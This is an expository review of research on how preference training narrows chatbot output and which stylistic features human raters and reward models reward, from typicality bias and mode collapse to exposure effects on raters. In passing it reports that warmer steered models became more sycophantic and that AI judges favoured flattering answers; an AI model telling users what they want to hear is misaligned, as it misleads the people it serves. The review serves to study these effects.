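*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this problem step by step. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the solution uses a multiplier λ to enforce that constraint. Differentiating with respect to the probability of each answer and setting the result to zero gives

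$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal trained model thus keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. If the reward contains the typicality bonus α log π_ref, that factor contains π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining the two powers gives Zhang and colleagues' result:

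$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The noise term drops out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes about coffee with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α/β is 1, training squares these probabilities, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two people who ask for a joke get the same one rises from 38% to 50%. If α/β is 4, the first joke's probability rises to 0.92, and two people get the same joke 85% of the time. With no bias, the three probabilities would not change.

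A better joke can still become more likely than a more typical one, but the bias means it has to be better by a larger margin. To become as likely as the first joke, the second would need a true usefulness about 0.51β higher without the bias and 1.02β higher when α/β is 1. The bias should therefore matter most for tasks with many good answers, such as writing jokes and stories, and least for tasks where one answer is clearly right.

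Collecting more labels would not solve the problem, because a reward model that estimates raters' preferences perfectly will reproduce their bias exactly. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) make this point in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, where they discuss Zhang and colleagues' work.

#### Why 0.57 does not fit the formula

The HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, has to be converted before it is used in this formula, because the units differ. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas 0.57 is the weight on the average log-probability per token. For an answer of 200 tokens, the matching weight on the total is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. If β is 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.03, which would hardly change the model's answers. Using 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7, and a model asked for a joke would tell its most likely one almost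 every time.

The exponent also depends heavily on β. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a β of 0.0001 in simulations with small models. At that value, the exponent for a 200-token answer would be almost 30 even after the correction, if the paper's rewards were on the same scale as HelpSteer's. Answers of different lengths also need different corrections, so the result is no longer a single power. The derivation makes it plausible that a typicality bias reduces variety, but it can't yet be used to predict by how much.

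#### Narrowing without biased raters

Training can narrow a model's answers even when α is zero. Suppose two jokes are equally good and equally probable, but the reward model mistakenly scores one of them 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies that joke's odds by e², or about 7.4, so the model tells it 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' equation leaves out this kind of error because its noise is the same for every answer to a prompt.

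*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in outputs to the goal of maximising average reward, which favours whatever scores highest. On this account, the KL penalty only holds this effect back and needs careful tuning to do so. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight small base models were rewarded for valid outputs, a criterion that doesn't involve human taste. As training raised the share of valid outputs to nearly 100%, the variety of those outputs fell towards zero in all eight models.

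A reward model's scores can also reflect biases from the language model it was built on, not just the preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and one based on Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The underlying language models' probabilities differed in the same way.

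Christian and colleagues studied words about values and did not estimate a general bonus for typical text. But their result means that when a reward model scores probable wording higher, the preference may not come from its raters. An estimate of α based on a reward model's scores would have this problem, but the HelpSteer estimate avoids it by using people's ratings directly.

### What happens to variety in practice

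Chatbots give strikingly similar answers. Zhang and colleagues show one telling the same joke about coffee getting mugged five times out of five. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have picked evenly among several options chose the same one in more than 94% of calls. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse, after the mode, or most frequent value, of a distribution.

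Character names in fiction are a clear example. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. With ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Elara and Elias were among the most common names.

The sharpening formula does not explain these names well. It makes the base model's most probable answers more frequent, but the names are orders of magnitude more common in model output than in human writing. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The model could have learned the pattern by imitating those stories, whether or not any rater liked it.

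#### The stage at which variety falls

Researchers can find out when variety disappears by testing the same model after each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a version from each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

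Two versions of Olmo 3, Think and Instruct, went through three training stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation then trained them on preference labels. This method has the same ideal solution as training with a separate reward model, but doesn't need one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check.

| Version | Change after imitation | Change after preference training | Change after checkable rewards | Diversity left |
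|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think lost most of its diversity before preference training, while Instruct lost a further 23 percentage points of the base model's diversity during it. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the example answers, which came from only two other models for Think and from a wider range of sources for Instruct. Six other versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight to checkable rewards kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity.

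Earlier raters' tastes may still have reached Think through its examples, because the two models that supplied them had been through post-training of their own. But GPT models judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so the 23 points are not a measure of human bias.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found a similar pattern when they measured how predictable stories were to a base model from another family. Zephyr's stories became 24.9% less surprising per token after imitation training and were still 24.0% less surprising after preference training. For OLMo-2, an earlier model from the Olmo series, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. By this measure, imitation training made both models' stories more predictable, and preference training did not increase their predictability further.

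Training can also increase variety. Instruct, which started from Think's first stage, regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity when it trained on broader examples. Preference training slightly raised Think's diversity on three maths and coding tasks. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same question match, for both models and people. On surveys, three of four chatbots gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents. On programming problems, some chatbots were less varied than human programmers and others more varied. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they had started out more or less varied than people.

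#### Is the lost variety worth keeping?

Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all answers and among only the correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of coding problems, 57% to 64% on maths problems, and 83% on a test of following instructions.

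The trade-off is harder to judge for stories, which have no correct answer. On a creative-writing task, both Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions trained directly on checkable rewards kept almost all of the base model's diversity but beat it only about half the time. A developer who reads one story at a time will see the improvement but not the repetition, which shows up only across many stories.

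The stories also became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. On the creative-writing task, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, and its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise in wording variety may reflect the settings, since Karouzos and colleagues sampled from the base model below its intended temperature, which can make a model repeat itself. Still, a reader who sees new wording each time may not notice how often the plot is the same. A rater's preference for familiar content could then narrow a model's answers as much as a preference for familiar phrasing could.

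### Can a model's style shape its raters?

So far, we have assumed that raters' taste is fixed. But if people come to like the style they read most, training could create a loop. Raters who read one model all day would come to prefer its voice, and training on their labels would make the next model use that voice more. Reading the next model's output would then strengthen their preference.

In ordinary practice, raters read a lot of text in one style, and developers collect new labels on each new model's answers before they train again. The loop also requires that reading this text change raters' taste, which is mostly conjecture. Laboratory studies of repetition make it plausible, but they used much simpler materials and at most a few dozen exposures.

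There is some evidence that labels reward particular models' styles. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how probable 4,800 answers were under one language model compared with several others, since an answer that is unusually probable under one model should resemble that model's style. They then checked whether five reward models scored such answers higher or lower.

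The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with the styles of some language models. The reward models scored the style higher in some of these cases and lower in others. By a rough measure, style accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of answers on average, and for 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may be rewarding styles that were common in their training data. The correlations could also come from real differences in quality or from preferences inherited from the base model, and they don't show what the raters had read.

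If labels favour a style, training will probably make it more common. Desai and colleagues found that a developer's style carries over from one model to the next. That is consistent with this effect, but reusing training data could also explain it.

#### Why a growing style proves little

A style can spread over several rounds of training even if raters' taste never changes. Suppose half of a model's answers are initially in its usual style, and each round starts with the model from the last one. If raters have a fixed liking for the style, each round multiplies the odds that an answer is in that style by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If their liking grows with exposure, the exponent is instead the share of answers in the style at the start of the round.

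| | Fixed taste | Taste grows with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| After round 1 | 62% | 62% |
| After round 2 | 73% | 75% |
| After round 3 | 82% | 87% |

The numbers are invented, but in both cases the style comes to dominate the model's output, and it would be hard to tell from that output alone which was happening. To detect a change in raters' taste, a researcher would have to show them the same pairs of answers again after several rounds and see whether their choices changed.

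Restarting each round from the original model would prevent most of the growth. The share would stay at 62% if the raters' taste were fixed. If their taste grew, the share would level off at about 66%, because each round would add only their latest preference to the same starting point. Wolf and colleagues describe both ways of starting a round, so the loop's potential strength depends partly on a routine engineering choice.

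Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this kind of training. Over the rounds, the reward models came closer to the preferences they were meant to learn, and the language models exploited the reward models' errors less. This is reassuring about repeated training, but it does not test the loop, because a large reward model stood in for the human raters and its preferences stayed the same throughout. If real raters' preferences drifted, a reward model could match them perfectly and still move further from what a newcomer would choose.

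Repeated selection can also reduce variety when the selection standard stays fixed. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated models trained repeatedly on selected samples of their own output. A small subgroup in the original data vanished or almost vanished when new samples replaced the old ones each time, but it shrank and survived when the old data was kept. The simulation used simple statistical distributions, so it can't show how fast this would happen with text. It suggests that keeping older and more varied material in training would slow the narrowing, whatever its cause.

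#### An analogous test with AI judges

To follow AI judges through training, Nik Khah and Bahreini had each training stage of OLMo-2 and Zephyr judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. Both models' writing became more predictable with training, and each model got better at predicting its own family's stories. If preference followed familiarity, the later stages should also have preferred predictable stories more strongly when judging.

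The trained judges were asked which of two stories was better, and in the main estimate no judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The test used ten prompts, so the margin of error is wide, and growth of about five points was still possible for the pairs that differed most. The judges never read stories from their own model family, so the test covers predictable writing in general and can't rule out a growing preference for their own family's style. A judge model also differs from a person who reads for months. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that anyone who gets used to a style will come to prefer it.

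Model style can also spread independently of raters' judgments, because developers use existing chatbots to write and rewrite training data. This may be why Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 sound so much like Claude. Raters also read chatbot text outside work, so a new rater may already know a style well, and a study that counts only hours on the job would underestimate that rater's exposure.

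## Which features of style do raters reward, and is familiarity the reason?

Estimates of typicality don't show which features of an answer raters respond to. In studies of particular features, people slightly preferred text with certain chatbot words and often favoured bold text and lists, but they tended to dislike padding and jargon when nothing else about the answer changed. None of these studies compared raters with more and less experience of AI text, so familiarity is only one possible reason for these preferences.

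### Favourite words

Chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether raters' preferences could be the cause. They first looked for words that become more common in post-training. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. Llama Base is a base model, while Llama Instruct has also had post-training, including training on preference labels. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and all but one of them more often than the real abstracts did.

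Because post-training includes more than preference training, Juzek and Ward also tested the words on people. They had Llama Instruct write 500 abstracts on each of 50 topics, then discarded any that were too long or short or that contained notorious AI words such as "delve". They scored the rest by how many words from their list each contained, giving more weight to words whose use had increased more. For 30 topics, they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length.

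The researchers recruited 400 people online from countries where English is widely used, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in such places. After excluding people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, they kept 4,039 ratings. Of the two abstracts, participants chose the one with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward's main test found this difference significant, but it treated every rating as independent even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate is again 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 49% to 55% and includes 50%, which would mean no preference. They report this estimate as highly significant, but the test compares it with zero instead of 50%.

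If the preference is real, it could still matter in training. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. If β is 0.1, training on that reward would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6.

The word "nuanced" seemed to have the opposite effect. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" does, which would fit with discounting. But they had not planned this comparison, and they caution that it needs more data. Judging from the averages, only about eight pairs contained the word, and those pairs may have differed in other ways.

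Llama Instruct wrote both abstracts in every pair, so the experiment tested whether people prefer certain words, but not whether they like the model's style as a whole.

### Length, formatting and jargon

Votes on public comparison sites show which features winning answers tend to have. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how strongly each feature was associated with winning, controlling for which models wrote the answers. The figures below come from the 127,092 votes for which they could measure every feature, and each figure compares answers that differ by one standard deviation in that feature.

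| Feature | Increase in the odds of winning | Win rate in an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | 16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | 11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | 8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headings | 6.8% | 51.6% |

Lists made no significant difference in this analysis. But longer answers usually contain more formatting, so the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate. In the same votes, the figure for bold text was 20.4% before Zilinskas and colleagues allowed for length and language. Bold text may also win votes because it often appears in well-organised answers.

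The link between bold text and winning was much weaker when people had exchanged several messages with the models before voting, while the link between vocabulary and winning hardly changed. People can see bold text at a glance but have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary, so appearance might matter less to people who have read more. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or tastes.

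In a 2023 experiment, Wu and Aji held content more constant by having GPT-4 write answers with chosen faults to 40 general questions. Crowd workers rated answers of about 100 words with several major factual errors above correct answers of about 50 words. Based on the scores, the longer, wrong answer would be expected to win 58% of the time. A smaller group of people with master's degrees preferred the short, correct answers. The crowd workers may have favoured length itself, or wanted more detail and failed to notice that it was false.

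#### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate features from content by rewriting each answer twice. To test length, for example, they had a language model lengthen an answer and then shorten the result. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so any general changes caused by rewriting should affect both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

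Leaving out ties, people chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time and the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time. Four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time. People and reward models agreed much more about lists, and the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People were about evenly split over answers that flattered the user, but AI judges chose them roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

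These results suggest that people who vote for longer answers often want the extra content, not the extra words. AI judges vary more. *Judging the Judges* compared answers with versions expanded to nearly three times the length. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually preferred the longer version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. All five judges nearly always preferred a complete answer to one cut short, so even those that penalized padding rewarded useful length. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) found that seven AI judges responded to length differently from people on Chatbot Arena. An AI judge's preference for long answers is therefore poor evidence about human raters.

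The evidence on formatting is less consistent. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study strongly favoured structured answers, while the two people who judged formatting for *Judging the Judges* had no clear preference. The studies used different texts, and lists probably help with some questions more than others, so a single figure for how much people like lists would be misleading.

### How reward models exaggerate raters' preferences

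Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' preferences in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data used to train them. When only one of two answers was a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Skywork's labels come from mixed sources, so these figures don't measure human taste alone.

The result for jargon shows how a reward model can reward a feature that its raters don't prefer. Expert answers often use technical terms, and raters may choose those answers for their expertise. A reward model trained on the labels can learn to reward the technical terms instead. It will then give high scores to answers with needless jargon, which people dislike.

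Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. They then trained the reward models to prefer the winning answer to the altered one. After training on 500 to 1,000 such examples for each feature, they checked how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of people.

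| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. Retraining hardly changed the reward models' scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The added examples always show the feature in a losing answer, which can teach a reward model to penalise a feature that people like. This may be why agreement about lists did not improve. The test pairs also came from much the same rewriting instructions as the training examples, so the method may work less well on ordinary answers.

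This method also uses people's judgments as the standard, so it can't remove a bias that those people share. Collecting the same judgments from people who rarely use chatbots would be one way to check for a bias that comes from habit.

### Confident and human-like tone

Earlier studies cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that confident wording can make people trust an answer more even when it is wrong. To isolate the effect of tone, the researchers randomly gave each explanation hedged, neutral or confident wording by changing only words such as "might", "likely" and "definitely". They also checked that these edits had not changed other features, such as length, so any difference in ratings between versions must be due to tone.

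Confident wording can sway language models too. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested a model that answered questions after receiving a misleading note. Assertive wording raised its error rate by 16 percentage points compared with hedged wording, and by 27 points when the note also gave a false rationale. This is only indirect evidence about AI judges, since the model was answering questions, not comparing the quality of texts.

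*HumT DumT* (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of preference labels and found that the chatbot answers raters preferred were about 4% less human-like in tone than those they rejected, except in greetings, where preferred answers were about 3% more human-like. The paper suggests that people may find a less human tone clearer and less deceptive. Raters could also have learned to expect that tone from chatbots, but the labels can't show whether they had.

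Familiarity and confidence could pull raters in opposite directions. Suppose a contractor has spent months reading a model that hedges most of its claims. The contractor should prefer hedged answers if familiarity matters more, but confident ones if confidence sounds competent regardless of what the contractor is used to. Comparing the contractor with a rater used to a more assertive model would help show which influence is stronger.

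### Trained writers and general readers

The largest difference between groups of readers comes from a study of literary prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Writers from leading US creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and examples. Then 28 of the writers, who did not judge their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

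Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and repeated the comparison. They report odds ratios, which are above 1 when readers favour AI writing. The percentages in brackets show roughly how often each group chose the AI passage as better written.

| Readers | AI given instructions and examples | AI fine-tuned on the author's works |
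|---|---|---|
| General readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Trained writers | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |

General readers already preferred ordinary AI prose to human writing. Trained writers strongly disliked ordinary AI prose but preferred the fine-tuned version to human writing. Readers didn't know the source in either case, so the trained writers must have objected to something in the text. The fine-tuned passages sounded much less like a chatbot, and the detector Pangram flagged only 3% of them, compared with 97% of the ordinary AI passages.

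Among trained writers, the ordinary passages that looked most AI-written to the detector were also the least popular. Clichés accounted for only 16.4% of this link. General readers showed no such dislike. Trained writers may notice chatbot habits that other readers miss. They may also prefer the prose that creative-writing programmes teach, and writers with the same training produced the human passages. In this experiment, a taste for that familiar style would look the same as better judgment.

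The groups may also have read with different amounts of care. Trained writers earned at least $75 for ten comparisons, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two 450-word passages in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute. They also required written reasons for each choice, which should have discouraged careless answers. Even so, general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, while trained writers agreed moderately.

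General readers seem to prefer AI prose outside this study too. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. But the quiz-takers chose to take part, and the models in the literary experiment date from 2024, so neither result is a reliable estimate of how often readers prefer current models' prose.

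#### What experts call slop

People often call poor text that seems AI-made "slop". In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields to define the term. Nine mentioned irrelevant material, seven factual errors and seven repetition. Only three mentioned tone. The experts complained about content as well as style, so being tired of a familiar voice can't fully explain their dislike of slop.

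Three professional copy-editors then marked problems in news articles and short answers to search questions. Overall, irrelevance, thin content and poor tone were the strongest signs that an editor would call a text slop. For the short answers, factual errors and poor structure mattered most. The editors often marked the same passages in news articles, but they barely agreed on which texts were slop overall. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini could not replace the editors, as they called only 3% to 8% of the texts slop, compared with about 35% for people.

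#### Experts who like the style

Experts sometimes rate AI-polished prose above the original. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), 20 researchers in natural language processing compared passages from papers written before ChatGPT with versions polished by GPT-3.5. They rated the polished versions clearer by 0.38 standard deviations and more exciting by 0.26, but trusted both versions about equally.

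In interviews afterwards, five of the researchers were generally negative about AI writing, even though ratings across the whole group favoured it. They guessed which passages were AI-polished but were not very sure. The polishing may also have improved the passages, since some prompts asked for better readability or coherence. The difference between these researchers and the trained writers suggests that expertise in literary style matters more than expertise in general, although the texts and tasks were also very different.

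### Why might raters like these features?

#### Ease of reading

People may prefer answers that take less effort to read. This fits their dislike of jargon and their higher clarity ratings for polished passages. It fits the word-choice experiment less well, because words such as "underscore" and "generalizability" are not especially easy to read, though they might be for people who see them often. Recording how fast each rater reads these words could test whether ease is the reason. If it is, the raters who read them fastest should like them most.

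#### A sign of effort or competence

Raters may take formal words, confident claims or neat formatting as evidence that an answer is good, which is often reasonable when they can't check the content. Not every feature has this effect, since people rejected added jargon. Experimenters could test this explanation by telling some raters which answers are correct before they judge overall quality. Style should influence these raters less than the others if raters use it as a clue to correctness, but about equally if they simply find it pleasant to read.

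#### Skimming

Juzek and Ward suggest that raters working quickly through unfamiliar text may rely on certain words instead of judging the argument. Their checks could not rule this out, because they kept ratings made in as little as 40% of the estimated minimum reading time. Skimming might also explain why bold text is more strongly linked to winning in short conversations. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters a tight time limit or plenty of time. Comparing fast and slow raters is less reliable, since they may also differ in skill or interest.

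#### Dialect and age

Some commentators suggest that words such as "delve" are more common in the English of the countries where many raters live. Juzek and Ward note that follow-up work has not confirmed this. They also suggest that young raters may favour words that were already becoming fashionable. Their participants were 30 years old on average, but the study reports no comparison by age and had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. To test either idea, researchers would need to show the same pairs to people of different ages and from different countries who use chatbots equally often. Otherwise, differences in exposure could look like differences in dialect or age.

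#### Prior exposure to AI text

By 2025, many raters had probably read a lot of chatbot prose, so they may have liked its words because they were used to them. Familiarity could explain why a preference persists or grows, but it can't easily explain how it began, because the first raters had no earlier chatbots to learn it from. Juzek and Ward cite evidence that almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before language models. The early labels might have reflected a slight existing preference, which exposure to chatbot prose might later have strengthened.

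The clearest test would again compare two groups with different reading histories, but it would assign people to the groups at random. Both groups would rate answers that were identical except for which of two sets of synonyms they used, with the sets equally common and equally formal. If each group came to prefer the words it had been reading, dialect and age could not explain the difference, because random assignment would balance them across the groups.

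A further change could show why exposure had this effect. Half of each group could read mostly accurate answers and the other half mostly inaccurate ones, with corrections shown after each answer. If raters like familiar words because they are easier to read, both halves should prefer them. If raters have learned to treat the words as a sign of quality, those who read mostly inaccurate answers should come to avoid the words.

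## How do ratings change as exposure accumulates?

No published study has randomly assigned preference raters to read one model's responses for weeks and then tested whether their choices changed. The closest evidence is a month-long trial in which people chatted with either a warm or a cold model. The warm model was much more engaging at first, but most of its lead disappeared as people tired of it and grew to like the cold one. Studies of language examiners seem to show the opposite, since examiners give higher marks to speakers whose accents they know.

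### A month with one model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity or subtracted from it. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings and talk about itself as a friend might. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one version for all four weeks, and either personal topics or UK policy to discuss.

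After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on three qualities. On average over the month, they rated the warm versions as more engaging and likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful.

| Quality | Warm versions' average lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| Likeable | 5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| Helpful | 0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |

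The warm versions' lead over the cold versions in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. From the first session to the last, the warm versions lost about 3.2 points and the cold versions gained about 3.6, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions.

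If repetition had only made people like things more, or only bored them, both ratings should have moved in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues describe the decline for the warm versions as habituation. Jokes and shared confidences may appeal at first because they are novel, whereas a plain manner has less novelty to lose. People may also have come to like the plain manner.

Alternatively, participants may have changed what they were comparing the model with. At first, they might have judged it against other chatbots they knew. After a few weeks, their own model would seem normal, and its rating would drift towards the middle of the scale whether it was warm or cold. In that case, people who used the cold model stopped noticing its coldness rather than learning to like it.

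Letting everyone try both versions at the end would have helped separate these explanations. If people had acquired a taste for the version they knew, users of the cold model should favour it more than users of the warm one do. If instead only their point of comparison had changed, the warm model might regain much of its original lead once people compared the two directly.

#### How much of the change came from exposure?

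The evidence that the gap narrowed is stronger than the evidence about why each rating moved. Participants were randomly assigned a version, but everyone was supposed to have the same number of sessions. Anything else that changed during the month, such as boredom with the study, could have affected both sets of ratings. If boredom lowered every rating by 0.1 points a session, the warm style itself would have lost only 0.07 points a session and the cold style would have gained 0.29, but the gap would still have narrowed by 0.36.

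Dropout is unlikely to explain the narrowing. About 91% of participants who had at least one conversation reached the final session, and this rate did not differ between versions.

Kirk and colleagues also ran a study in which 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Participants in both studies came from the same pool but were not randomly assigned between them, so differences between people with one session and people with a month of sessions might have causes other than exposure.

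The warm and cold versions also differed in more than style, because steering the model to be warmer made it more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, although both settings were more extreme than those in the month-long trial. Participants might have tired of the model agreeing with them as well as of its warm voice. The moderately warm version was also more appealing than the warmest one.

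#### Helpfulness stayed level

Helpfulness ratings for the warm and cold models were almost the same and did not diverge during the month. The scale was sensitive enough to show differences of a few points. People who discussed personal topics rated the model 4.34 points less helpful on average than those who discussed policy, and helpfulness ratings for personal conversations fell by 0.28 points a session.

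This result fits the prediction that exposure to a voice affects liking more than judgments of substance. But participants rated how helpful a conversation felt, and no one checked whether the model's statements were true. The result suggests that familiarity with a warm or cold tone may matter little when developers ask which response is more helpful, but that raters may also count how engaging a response is when asked which is better overall.

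#### Liking a model less but missing it more

As the warm versions became less engaging, participants felt sadder each Friday about the week's conversations ending. Their sadness rose an average of 1.92 points a week across all versions, and more steeply for the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between liking an experience and wanting more of it, and they classified 23% of participants as liking the model less but wanting it more over the month.

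A person's attachment to a model is therefore a poor guide to how they would rate its answers. For example, someone might miss a chatbot they can no longer use even though they had grown tired of its jokes.

#### Chatting is not the same as rating

These participants chose from a menu of topics, talked to one model and rated their own experience, whereas contractors who compare answers for a living usually judge two answers against each other and follow instructions about what counts as good. The participants' twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, which a contractor could exceed in a day.

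Exposure could also affect raters differently when they see two answers together. Participants' ratings may have converged because they came to see their own model as normal, in which case a contractor comparing a warm answer with a cold one would still see the contrast. But if the ratings converged because participants tired of jokes and displays of feeling, the contractor might tire of them too. The trial can't show which would happen because no one compared the versions after a month of use.

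The results show that a first impression can be a poor guide to later preferences. Kirk and colleagues warn that training on brief encounters will overestimate how much people like warm models in the long run. In their trial, the warm versions' lead in engagingness was nearly three times as large in the first session as at the end. Many chatbot users talk to the same model for months, so an experienced rater may predict their tastes better than a newcomer. In that case, the change in the experienced rater's preferences would be useful information rather than a bias.

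### Examiners who know the accent

Language tests allow people with different histories to judge exactly the same performance, which the chatbot trial did not. In *The contribution of interlanguage phonology accommodation to inter-examiner variation*, Carey and Mannell (2009) played recordings of three speaking tests to 99 examiners for IELTS, a widely used English test. The speakers had Chinese, Korean and Indian accents, and the examiners worked in India, Hong Kong, Australia, New Zealand and Korea. The researchers used a questionnaire to find out which accents each examiner had heard over a long period.

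At the time, IELTS examiners scored pronunciation as 2, 4, 6 or 8. For every speaker, examiners who knew that speaker's accent were more likely to give at least a 6.

| Speaker's accent | Gave 6 or more: examiners who knew the accent | Gave 6 or more: examiners who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 65.6% | 42.1% |
| Korean | 83.3% | 59.0% |
| Indian | 77.1% | 42.2% |
| All three | 75.0% | 46.8% |

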